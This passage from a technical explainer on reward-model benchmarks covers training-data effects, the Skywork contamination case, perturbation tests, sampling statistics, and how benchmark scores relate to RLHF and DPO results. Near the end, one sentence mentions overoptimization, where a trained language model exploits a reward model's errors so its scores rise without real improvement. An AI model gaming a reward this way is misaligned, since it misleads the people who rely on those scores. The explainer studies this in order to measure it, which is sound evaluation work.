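| 72B, RMB harmlessness | No | 69.0 | 68.6 | 63.7 |
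| 72B, RM-Bench math | Yes | 72.8 | 73.7 | 87.8 |
| 72B, RM-Bench math | No | 70.0 | 71.6 | 87.5 |

RLHFlow gives the best math score and the worst harmlessness score at both model sizes. The math result is more reliable than the harmlessness result because it barely changes with style control. For the 7B model, the harmlessness gap between the best and worst datasets is 9.9 points with style control and only 2.4 without it.

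The training pairs can affect scores more than the size of the model. In math, without style control, going from a 7B to a 72B model trained on HelpSteer2 adds one point, while keeping the 7B model and training it on RLHFlow instead adds seven.

This experiment can't show which property of RLHFlow helps. RLHFlow has about 800,000 pairs, compared with 7,000 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues also used batches of 128 pairs for HelpSteer2 and 512 for the others, so one pass through the data updates the model about 55 times for HelpSteer2 and 1,560 times for RLHFlow. RLHFlow's size also needs checking, because the paper's text has "800K" in the dataset's name but the link in its footnote has "80K".

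#### More pairs or better pairs?

More data isn't always better. Liu and colleagues trained two base models on Preference 700K, a collection from the RLHFlow project, on their own 378,000 pairs, and on the roughly 80,000 that they selected from those:

| Base model | Training pairs | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 700,000 | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 378,000 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 |
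| Llama 3.1 8B | 80,000 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 700,000 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 378,000 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80,000 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 |

They describe the result as quality over quantity, but for the Llama model, Chat Hard accounts for 5.0 of the 5.6 points between the largest dataset and the smallest. The Skywork data, unlike Preference 700K, includes OffsetBias, whose rejected responses are attractive but flawed, like those from LLMBar in Chat Hard. So the smaller dataset may score higher mainly because some of its pairs resemble the test, rather than because its pairs are better overall.

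In the same paper, Liu and colleagues kept the 80,000 pairs fixed and trained the Gemma model with the Bradley-Terry loss and seven alternatives. Bradley-Terry scored highest at 93.8, six alternatives scored between 92.3 and 93.7, and cross-entropy scored 87.6. Excluding cross-entropy, changing the loss moved the score by at most 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 points from changing the data.

#### Tulu, Skywork or both

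The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on Tulu and Skywork data have different Ties scores, but their training sets also differ in size. The Tulu data has 270,000 pairs, labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data is the 80,000-pair collection.

| Base model | Training data | Average | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 63.5 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
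| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 63.7 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 64.5 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
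| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 73.3 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

With the Llama model, Skywork's average is only 1.1 points higher than Tulu's, but Skywork scores 16 points higher in Focus and 13 points lower in Factuality. A developer who cared about hallucinations and chose by the average would pick the wrong dataset. Combining the two datasets gives the best average on every base model for which Malik and colleagues tried it, and keeps most of each dataset's strength.

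Focus uses the same method as LLMBar, so the similarity between OffsetBias and the test may explain part of Skywork's advantage here too.

Each row is the best of several training runs with different settings. With the Tulu model and the Tulu data, the average ranges from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This range of about 14 points, on identical pairs, is larger than any difference between the datasets' averages in the table. Without some tuning for each dataset, a comparison of two datasets may only show which one suits the chosen settings.

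### The Skywork contamination case

The Skywork models ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. By then, the RewardBench team had told Skywork's developers that some of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, described the overlap on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

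#### How the script finds matches

Lambert's script lists every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words (an n-gram, where *n* is the number of words) in each prompt. A training prompt counts as contaminated if it shares even one of these n-grams with a RewardBench prompt.

The script also counts the shared runs, which gives a score for each match. If two prompts have one unbroken passage of *L* words in common, with *L* at least 13 and no repeated runs, the score is

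$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1) = 7L - 63$$

Lambert's three examples score 2,128, 350 and 294. One is a long prompt for a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, one asks the model to act as a novelist, and one asks for TikTok advertising keywords. Solving for the passage length *L* gives exactly 313, 59 and 51 words. Three whole numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, so these are almost certainly long copied passages.

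The matches were concentrated in math and code:

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Math | 233 |
| Code, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 65 |
| AlpacaEval and MT-Bench | 42 |
| LLMBar | 36 |
| Total | 673 |

Each of the six languages has 44 to 53 matches. The code pairs use the same tasks in every language, so about 50 tasks probably account for nearly all 297 matches. The total may also count some prompts twice, because the script searches each source in the Skywork data separately and adds the results. The matches cover at most 23% of RewardBench.

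Most of the contaminated training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct generated. In the Magpie method, a language model receives an empty chat template and fills in a user's question. The method doesn't copy existing prompts, so Lambert hadn't expected any overlap with the benchmark. He thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of the overlapping prompts and the model then reproduced them. Some LLMBar prompts come from Alpaca, a popular training set that Llama could also have been trained on.

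#### What version 0.2 removed

Liu and colleagues ran the script on their own data and on two other popular datasets:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Version 0.2 removed all 4,957 matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra, leaving about 77,000 pairs. This cut the number of matching training prompts by 92% but the number of matching RewardBench prompts by only 32%, so calling the dataset "decontaminated" overstates the result.

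Many of the matches may be stock phrases or opening lines that a lot of prompts share, rather than copied prompts. Removing 4,957 training prompts eliminated 213 matches in RewardBench, or about 23 training prompts per match. It seems unlikely that Llama reproduced 213 prompts that many times each. Some of the matches were surely copies, though, like Lambert's examples.

#### Why the scores went up

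Liu and colleagues then retrained both models on version 0.2:

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, version 0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

The paper reports that scores rose in every category except Chat, which is true of the 8B model but not of the 27B model. The 27B model's score rose in Chat and fell in Chat Hard.

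Removing the contaminated pairs raised the scores, but contamination could still have added points to the original scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, which would explain the rise. For example, if familiar prompts had added 0.4 points and the conflicting labels had subtracted 0.9, removing the pairs would raise the score by 0.5.

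Besides changing the data, Liu and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop retraining, which they hadn't mentioned doing for the original models. This could have raised the scores by itself. Some of the differences are also tiny. Chat has 358 pairs, so the 8B model's 1.1-point drop there amounts to four pairs.

Some evidence suggests that the overlap didn't help much. About 79% of the matches were in math and code, which make up the Reasoning section, and both models improved there. Liu and colleagues also removed every remaining match and trained again, with virtually identical results. One reason may be that the script compares only prompts. Training on a test question with different responses doesn't teach a reward model which of the test's responses is better. Overlap in the responses and their labels would help far more, but this case provides no evidence about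 that.

A better test would split RewardBench into prompts that match the training pairs and prompts that don't. If contamination helped, the original model's advantage over the retrained one should be larger on the matching prompts. This comparison largely cancels out the general effects of better labels or early stopping, and it needs no new training.

The retrained 27B model's improvement on RewardBench didn't carry over to RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts. Its average on RewardBench 2 is 75.3, compared with 75.8 for the original model. Its math score fell from 70.5 to 67.2, a difference of six items, although its Reasoning score on RewardBench had risen. Neither drop is large enough to mean much.

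### What n-gram matching misses

Searching for seven-word matches finds copied text but misses paraphrased questions, which a language model can now produce at almost no cost. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang adds that multiple-choice questions can go undetected if someone shuffles the options or changes "A)" to "a."

Lambert's script also can't match a prompt of fewer than seven words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It reads only the first message of each training conversation, although the HelpSteer2 conversations in the Skywork data average 3.9 turns. It uses a standard text-processing function that ignores single characters by default, so it falsely matches math problems that differ only in single-digit numbers.

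Even if the preference pairs contain no test questions, the base model may have been trained on those questions and their answers before reward-model training. Zhilin Wang suspects an effect like this in Skywork-Reward-V2, where the Llama model beats the Qwen3 model of the same size by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. He presents the two models as trained on the same data, but the Llama scores match those of the 40M version, which was trained on more. With the standard Llama model, the gaps are still large, at 10.2 and 6.6 points, but a better base model could also explain them.

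Developers can also fit a benchmark whose text isn't in their training data, by trying many mixtures of data and keeping the one that scores best. After releasing the first Skywork models, Liu and colleagues filtered their data further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench. They held these models back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. Malik and colleagues see signs of the same problem in other developers' models. Those models' scores on the old and new RewardBench agree less closely than the scores of models Malik's team trained, which the team hadn't tuned to either benchmark.

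This kind of overfitting can spread from one model to others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Agreement among those 16 is much weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent models.

### The repeated-letter test

When developers don't publish their training data, nobody else can search it for matches with benchmark items. Zhilin Wang ran into this problem in July 2025, when he found Skywork-Reward-V2's scores suspiciously good. He was especially suspicious of the JudgeBench results, where a small scalar model did about as well as a reasoning model that writes thousands of words before answering. The developers had added public preference pairs from more than 40 sources to version 0.2 of their earlier dataset, but hadn't released the combined data.

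Zhilin Wang noticed that JudgeBench's 154 knowledge prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, so that K becomes "KKKKK". The instruction probably makes the answer easier for a program to extract, but it has nothing to do with the question. Wang deleted it from the prompts and deleted the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer once, so the same response in each pair was still correct.

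| Reward model | Original | After the deletion | Drop in points | Drop in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

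The 40M model scored almost six points above the standard 8B model before the repeated letters were removed and about three points below it afterward. The change erased whatever the 40M model had gained on these questions from training on about 14 million more pairs. Zhilin Wang concludes that it is substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the other models are. He says the benchmark may have been in its training data, but this is not certain.

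The difference is probably not just chance. If every changed verdict went from right to wrong, the 40M model's extra loss of 14 pairs compared with the standard model would be almost three standard errors. If some verdicts changed the other way, it would be fewer standard errors. His table shows only the totals, so it's not possible to tell from it which happened.

#### Other explanations for the drop

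The 40M model could have overfit to the instruction without having seen the test questions. It may have trained on other multiple-choice questions with the same instruction and learned to look for the answer in the repeated letters. Those questions probably didn't come from MMLU-Pro, which doesn't use the instruction, but another dataset could include it.

The deletion might also make the task harder. All five models lost at least 4.6 points, including the two from 2024, whose scores were never high enough to look suspicious. A clear final answer may help any reward model identify the claim it has to evaluate, and the 40M model might depend on this more than the others do.

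Two further tests could separate these explanations:

- Change the instruction instead of deleting it, for example by having the model write the letter four times or put it in brackets. A model that needs a clear final answer should do well with either version, while one that has learned the exact format should still lose points.
- Keep the instruction and use new questions. The 616 knowledge pairs that Tan and colleagues left out of JudgeBench would do. If the 40M model did equally well on them, it would have learned the format and not the particular questions. If it did much worse, memorization would be the likelier explanation, unless the other pairs had leaked too.

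RewardBench 2 offers some evidence in Skywork's favor. The standard 8B model and the 40M model both score highly on it, and the benchmark's data appeared only about a month before Zhilin Wang's post, so contamination would have had little time to affect these scores. The repeated-letter test is therefore a good reason to distrust the 40M model's JudgeBench score, but not to dismiss the whole series.

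### Remedies and their costs

Publishing the training data is the most effective remedy for contamination. Lambert could find the overlap in the first Skywork dataset because it was public, and the developers could then fix it. But publishing can put developers at a disadvantage, because the RewardBench leaderboard now flags models trained on that dataset, while a developer who keeps contaminated data private gets no flag. Some companies also have business reasons not to publish.

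Zhilin Wang compares the situation to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and won't pay extra for quality, so the owners of good cars stop selling. If leaderboards reward high scores regardless of the training data, developers who train openly and carefully may also give up.

His short-term proposal is to label every model on a leaderboard as open-source, open-weight or closed. "Open-source" would mean that others have the data and can reproduce the training, and "open-weight" would mean that they can only download the finished model. Labeling takes almost no effort and removes the incentive to hide data to avoid a flag. It doesn't show whether a particular model is contaminated, though, so readers would still have to decide how much to discount the scores of open-weight models.

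A private test set is harder to train on, and Zhilin Wang points to Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard as an example to follow. But outsiders can't check the labels in a private set. Researchers found many of the known problems with reward-model benchmarks by reading the items. These problems include the formatting difference in RewardBench's math pairs and the repeated letters in JudgeBench. The organizers also have to run every model themselves, and testing a commercial judge means sending the private items to the company that operates it.

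Malik and colleagues instead used mostly new prompts for RewardBench 2, and a check against 20 common evaluations of language models found no overlap. New prompts also make it easier to tell whether a reward-model benchmark predicts real performance. If a benchmark takes its questions from MATH and researchers then test its predictions against MATH, contamination can raise both scores and make the benchmark look more predictive than it is. But new prompts take a lot of work. The team started with about 3,000 and kept 1,865 after checking and filtering. This work has to be repeated because the prompts are no longer new once released.

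Altering the test items, as Zhilin Wang did, is the easiest check and doesn't require access to the training data. Benchmark maintainers could run several such alterations on every model and publish the drops in score next to the original scores. The checks would become less useful once developers knew about them, because developers can train on altered items too. Maintainers could reduce this problem by choosing new alterations for each release of the leaderboard and announcing them only afterwards.

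## Deciding what a difference between two published scores shows

Two published scores can differ because the tests weren't the same, because of chance, or because one reward model is more accurate than the other. Comparing them therefore requires checking that the protocols match and that sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Even a real advantage on a benchmark may disappear in practice, so a reader also needs to check whether the difference matters when the models are used.

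For example, in their paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues report an average RewardBench 2 score of 78.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Malik and colleagues report 75.8% on the same benchmark for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older model by the same developers with more than three times as many parameters. If the 2.4-point difference is real, a developer could get better judgments at a lower cost by switching to the newer model.

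### Match the protocols

Two published scores should match in benchmark version, items, format, verdict rule, averaging method, style control and training data. The quickest check is to look for a table that includes both models, and here both papers have one. The older model's six domain scores are the same in both tables. The newer model averages 78.4% in the table by Malik and colleagues. This differs from its average in the other table mainly because its Precise Instruction Following score is 50.0% instead of 49.1%, a difference of 1.5 items. Such close agreement suggests that both teams used the same version, items and averaging method. When both scores come from one table, the difference between the models becomes 2.6 points.

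Both models are scalar classifiers, so judging prompts and the order of the responses don't affect their scores. RewardBench 2 has no style control, so the scores can't differ in that respect either. The older model's 40.3% in Precise Instruction Following equals 64.5 of 160 items. Half an item can only come from partial credit for a tie, so RewardBench 2's script apparently splits the point when a scalar model gives two responses the same top score. A rewritten script that counted ties as failures would produce slightly lower scores.

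The two models were trained on different data. The newer model was trained on 26 million unreleased pairs, so outsiders can search only the older model's data for benchmark items.

Other comparisons start with a mismatch. Published subset scores can repair some of them:

| Mismatch | Can published scores repair it? |
|---|---|
| Micro-average in one study, macro-average in the other | Yes, with subset scores and item counts, as for JudgeBench |
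| One study leaves out a whole domain, such as Ties | Yes, by leaving the same domain out of the other average |
| One study leaves out some items within a domain | No, unless the other study published its verdict on every item |
| Pairs in one study, lists in the other | No, because pairwise accuracy gives only a range for lists |
| Different judging prompts, templates or response orders | No, someone has to run the model again |
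| Style control in only one study | Only if that study also published its uncontrolled scores |
| Possible overlap with the training data | No, someone has to test the model on new or altered items |

Liu and colleagues report RMB scores of 76.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in one table and 73.8% for GPT-4o in another. The 76.2% covers only lists, while the 73.8% also includes pairs, so the 2.4-point difference compares results on different parts of the benchmark. Other scores in the same tables allow matched comparisons. GPT-4o scores 66.1% on lists and the Skywork model scores 81.2% on the full benchmark, so the Skywork model leads by 10.1 points on lists and 7.4 on the full benchmark.

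A difference in input format can't be corrected this way, because the score under one format can't be calculated from the score under another. Input format can also matter more than anything else on the list. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* describes a test in which the reward model should score the more pleasant of two situations higher. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B got 41.7% right when the prompt was a fixed question, which is worse than guessing, and 69.3% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation.

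### Check the sampling error

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions a reward model could face, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to each side contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

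| Accuracy | Items | Example of a set this size | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350 | JudgeBench, first part | 2.1 | ±4 |
| 80% | 42 | JudgeBench coding | 6.2 | ±12 |
| 40% | 160 | Precise Instruction Following | 3.9 | ±8 |
| 95% | 495 | Focus | 1.0 | ±2 |

The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini (high) judged all 42 JudgeBench coding pairs correctly, which gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a better method for extreme scores, runs from about 92% to 100%.

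The formula also assumes that the items are independent. RM-Bench's 11,943 comparisons come from 1,327 prompts, with nine comparisons per prompt, and a model that misses an error in one version of an answer will probably miss it in others. At 70% accuracy, the interval is ±0.8 points if every comparison is treated as independent and ±2.5 points if each prompt is counted as one item. The correct interval is between these two, so the wider one is the safer choice when only one can be reported.

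#### Why two models need a paired test

Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap wastes information when both models judged the same items. Some items are hard for every model, so a sample with many hard items lowers both scores, and much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference between them.

McNemar's test uses this. It ignores the items that both models got right or both got wrong, and looks only at those where exactly one was right. If *b* is the number that only model A got right and *c* the number that only model B got right, the statistic is

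$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two models were equally accurate, *b* and *c* would differ only by chance, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Here are two sets of invented counts for a benchmark with 350 items. In both, model A gets 280 items right (80%) and model B gets 266 right (76%):

| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 256 | 216 |
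| Only A right (*b*) | 24 | 64 |
| Only B right (*c*) | 10 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 20 |
| McNemar's statistic | 14² / 34 = 5.8 | 14² / 114 = 1.7 |
| *p*-value | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.8 to 7.2 points | −2.0 to 10.0 points |

The four-point lead is good evidence for model A if the two models mostly agree, but weak evidence if they often disagree. A reader can't determine which case applies from the accuracies alone. When *b* + *c* is small, say below 25, an exact binomial test is safer than the formula.

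#### The two Skywork models

McNemar's test covers a set of equally weighted items, but RewardBench 2 averages six domains of different sizes. For such a macro-average over *K* domains, the standard errors combine as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_k \text{SE}_k^2}$$

Treating the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the newer Skywork model and 1.1 for the older one. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 1.6 points, and its 95% interval would run from −0.6 to 5.8. If their mistakes overlapped as much as the domain scores allow, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points and the interval would run from 1.2 to 4.0.

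So the published scores aren't enough to tell whether the lead is more than chance. Two models from the same developers probably share many mistakes, which makes the lead more likely to be real, but checking this would require both models' verdicts on every item.

With those verdicts, a bootstrap is the simplest method. A script draws items at random from each domain, with replacement, until it has a new set of the original size. It then calculates both models' averages on that set and subtracts one from the other. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* uses 10,000 repetitions for its bias scores and resamples related comparisons together, which avoids the independence problem. The intervals also show where the paper has too little data. It has only 78 pairs about religion, and four of the five main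 reward models have intervals there that include zero.

#### Variation that the items don't explain

An interval based on items describes only one trained model, and training that model again with a different random seed can give a different score. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes. One pair scores 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other scores 72.9 and 71.9. They don't explain these gaps, but different seeds would. Showing that a new training method adds one point therefore takes several training runs of each method.

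Even a finished model's score can shift slightly. Two tables in the same paper list RewardBench 2 scores for the same 17 reward models, and a model's two scores differ by up to 0.6 points.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of having people check preference labels, using a different subset of data for each. Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The simplest method raised the score by 0.4 points, less than that difference. The full method raised it by 3.2 points, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of subset.

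Scores from generative judges also vary from run to run. Suppose a judge's verdicts are random on 20% of 350 items, with an equal chance of being right or wrong, and never change on the rest. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs. Averaging five runs reduces this to about 0.5 points but doesn't reduce the error from having only 350 items.

Luck also raises the top score on a leaderboard. If 20 equally good models had independent standard errors of 1.1 points each, the highest score would be, on average, about two points above the models' true accuracy. Models tested on the same items share some of their error, so the real effect is smaller, but a new leader's margin will often shrink on another test.

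### Ask whether the difference matters in use

Benchmark accuracy is much better evidence of how well a reward model will pick the best of several responses (best-of-N selection) than of how well it will work for training a language model with reinforcement learning.

#### Best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of math, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They then calculated how well it would have scored if each of 113 reward models had picked its answers. The 0.87 correlation is between these results and the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. Its 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models were independent, but many of them are related, so the true interval is wider.

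Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain. Math scores predicted results on math and coding tests especially well. Focus and Ties correlated less.

The researchers also generated responses with stronger language models, but so many of the 16 responses were right that the reward model's choice hardly mattered. The 0.87 therefore applies when the language model is often wrong. With a stronger model, even a large difference in benchmark score may have little effect on how often the chosen response is right.

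A high correlation across all models also doesn't mean that small score differences are informative. The paper gives full results for 17 of the reward models, including three that were trained on swapped labels and do very badly. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-N results is 0.92 across all 17 models, but 0.66 without those three. The benchmark easily separates broken reward models from working ones, but it ranks the working ones less reliably.

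#### Reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues then used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The trained models' scores are averages over nine tests, on which Tulu started at 54.1:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on swapped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
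| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage as Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matching reward models did about equally well, although their RewardBench 2 scores spanned 19 points. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved Tulu by at most 2.3 points, even though they had the best results in best-of-N selection. Changing the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point didn't close the gap.

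Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is +0.72. Excluding the three trained on swapped labels changes it to −0.72, because the highest scorers come from a different model lineage than the policy. This reversal shows that a correlation over a few hand-picked models depends mostly on which ones the researchers picked, not that accuracy is harmful.

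The evidence about lineage is fairly convincing, though it comes from only three reward models and one starting model. The evidence about prompts is weaker. The two reward models in the last row learned only from the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training. But they also did worse than most of the matching models in best-of-N selection, so they may be less suited to these tests.

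Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. A developer working with Tulu, for example, would train a new reward model from a Tulu checkpoint on the same data.

#### Training judged by human votes

Frick and colleagues tested PPE with human votes instead of automatic tests. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of nine reward models scored all the responses, and its favorite became the chosen response in a training pair, with a lower-ranked one as the rejected response. DPO training on these pairs gave nine language models, which differed only in the reward model behind them. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on these models and three unmodified ones. The table shows how far each trained model's Arena score was above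 or below that of the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Reward model used for training | Change in Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 |

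The 95% interval for each model's own score is about ±9 points. Four of the nine reward models, all of them popular and highly ranked at the time, produced no measurable improvement. Even the gap between the best and the worst is modest, since a lead of 44 Arena points means winning about 56% of votes.

With DPO, lineage doesn't seem to have mattered as it did with PPO. InternLM2-7B-Reward did well although it comes from an unrelated family, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B didn't help although it shares the trained model's family. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so the trained model has less chance to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, but nine runs are too few to show that this is the reason.

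The paper's main correlation between PPE and these results is 0.77. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong. Among the metrics, accuracy on single pairs predicted the Arena scores best, while a reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models in the test set had almost no correlation with them.

#### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

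*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy produced language models of different quality, and how the researchers measured accuracy strongly affected how well it predicted that quality. They add that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization, in which the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes and its scores rise without real improvement.

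*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) by Razin and colleagues helps explain why a reward model's accuracy in RLHF may be quite different from its accuracy on a benchmark. The prompts and responses in a benchmark are mostly different from those the model scores in RLHF.

An example shows why the variance of the scores, which Razin and colleagues also study, can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose that a language model writes three responses with equal probability. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push towards a response is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score:

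| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Middle response | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Worst response | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Push towards the best response | 0.003 | 0.167 |

Model B ranks the two weaker responses in the wrong order, but it pushes the language model towards the best response 50 times as strongly as model A does. Training with model A would be very slow. The spread of scores also depends on the language model. If the language model almost never wrote the best response, model B's scores would mostly be 0.10 and 0.20, and its advantage would shrink. So no single reward model is best for training every language model.

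In this example, GRPO's rescaling of the scores would remove most of model B's advantage. Before choosing a reward model, it therefore helps to score a few hundred responses from the language model that will be trained and look at both the accuracy and the spread.

### When benchmarks disagree

Another way to judge a difference is to check whether it appears on other benchmarks. How much this check shows depends on how closely the benchmarks usually agree, and published correlations between them vary widely. Malik and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang cites the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper's correlation of only 0.03 between PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2.

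The choice of models explains much of this. The high correlations come from the 17 reward models used in the PPO experiment. Leaving out the three models trained on swapped labels lowers the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes from 0.89 to 0.46. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench falls less, from 0.96 to 0.78, probably because both mostly test correctness.

The 0.03 correlation between the two benchmarks also depends on which models are included. The main results table in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper includes eight open reward models by other teams or from the first Skywork series, and the correlation among those eight is 0.80. The 0.03 appears to come from a larger group of leading models. Anyone who cites agreement between benchmarks should therefore say which models it covers.

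Liu and colleagues found a similar limit for the original RewardBench. Its scores correlate positively with scores on newer benchmarks overall, but as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer benchmarks may rise, stay the same or fall. A gain from 91 to 94 on RewardBench is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model has improved in general.

#### Testing models where they disagree

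Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose test items on which reward models disagreed, in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They took 1,000 prompts from existing tests, rewritten to reduce contamination, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every response. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, a script selected the ten response pairs on which the two models' score differences were furthest apart. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which response in each pair was better, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the 450 decisions into a ranking of the reward models.

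The result looks very different from RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with Claude on disputed pairs | Rank of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% | 1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% | 2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% | 4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% | 10 |

The model with the highest RewardBench 2 score comes last in this ranking. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks can overestimate how robust a model is. The test includes only the pairs on which the model differs most from a rival, so an agreement of 24.9% doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong. Two reward models could agree on 95% of ordinary pairs and still rank far apart.

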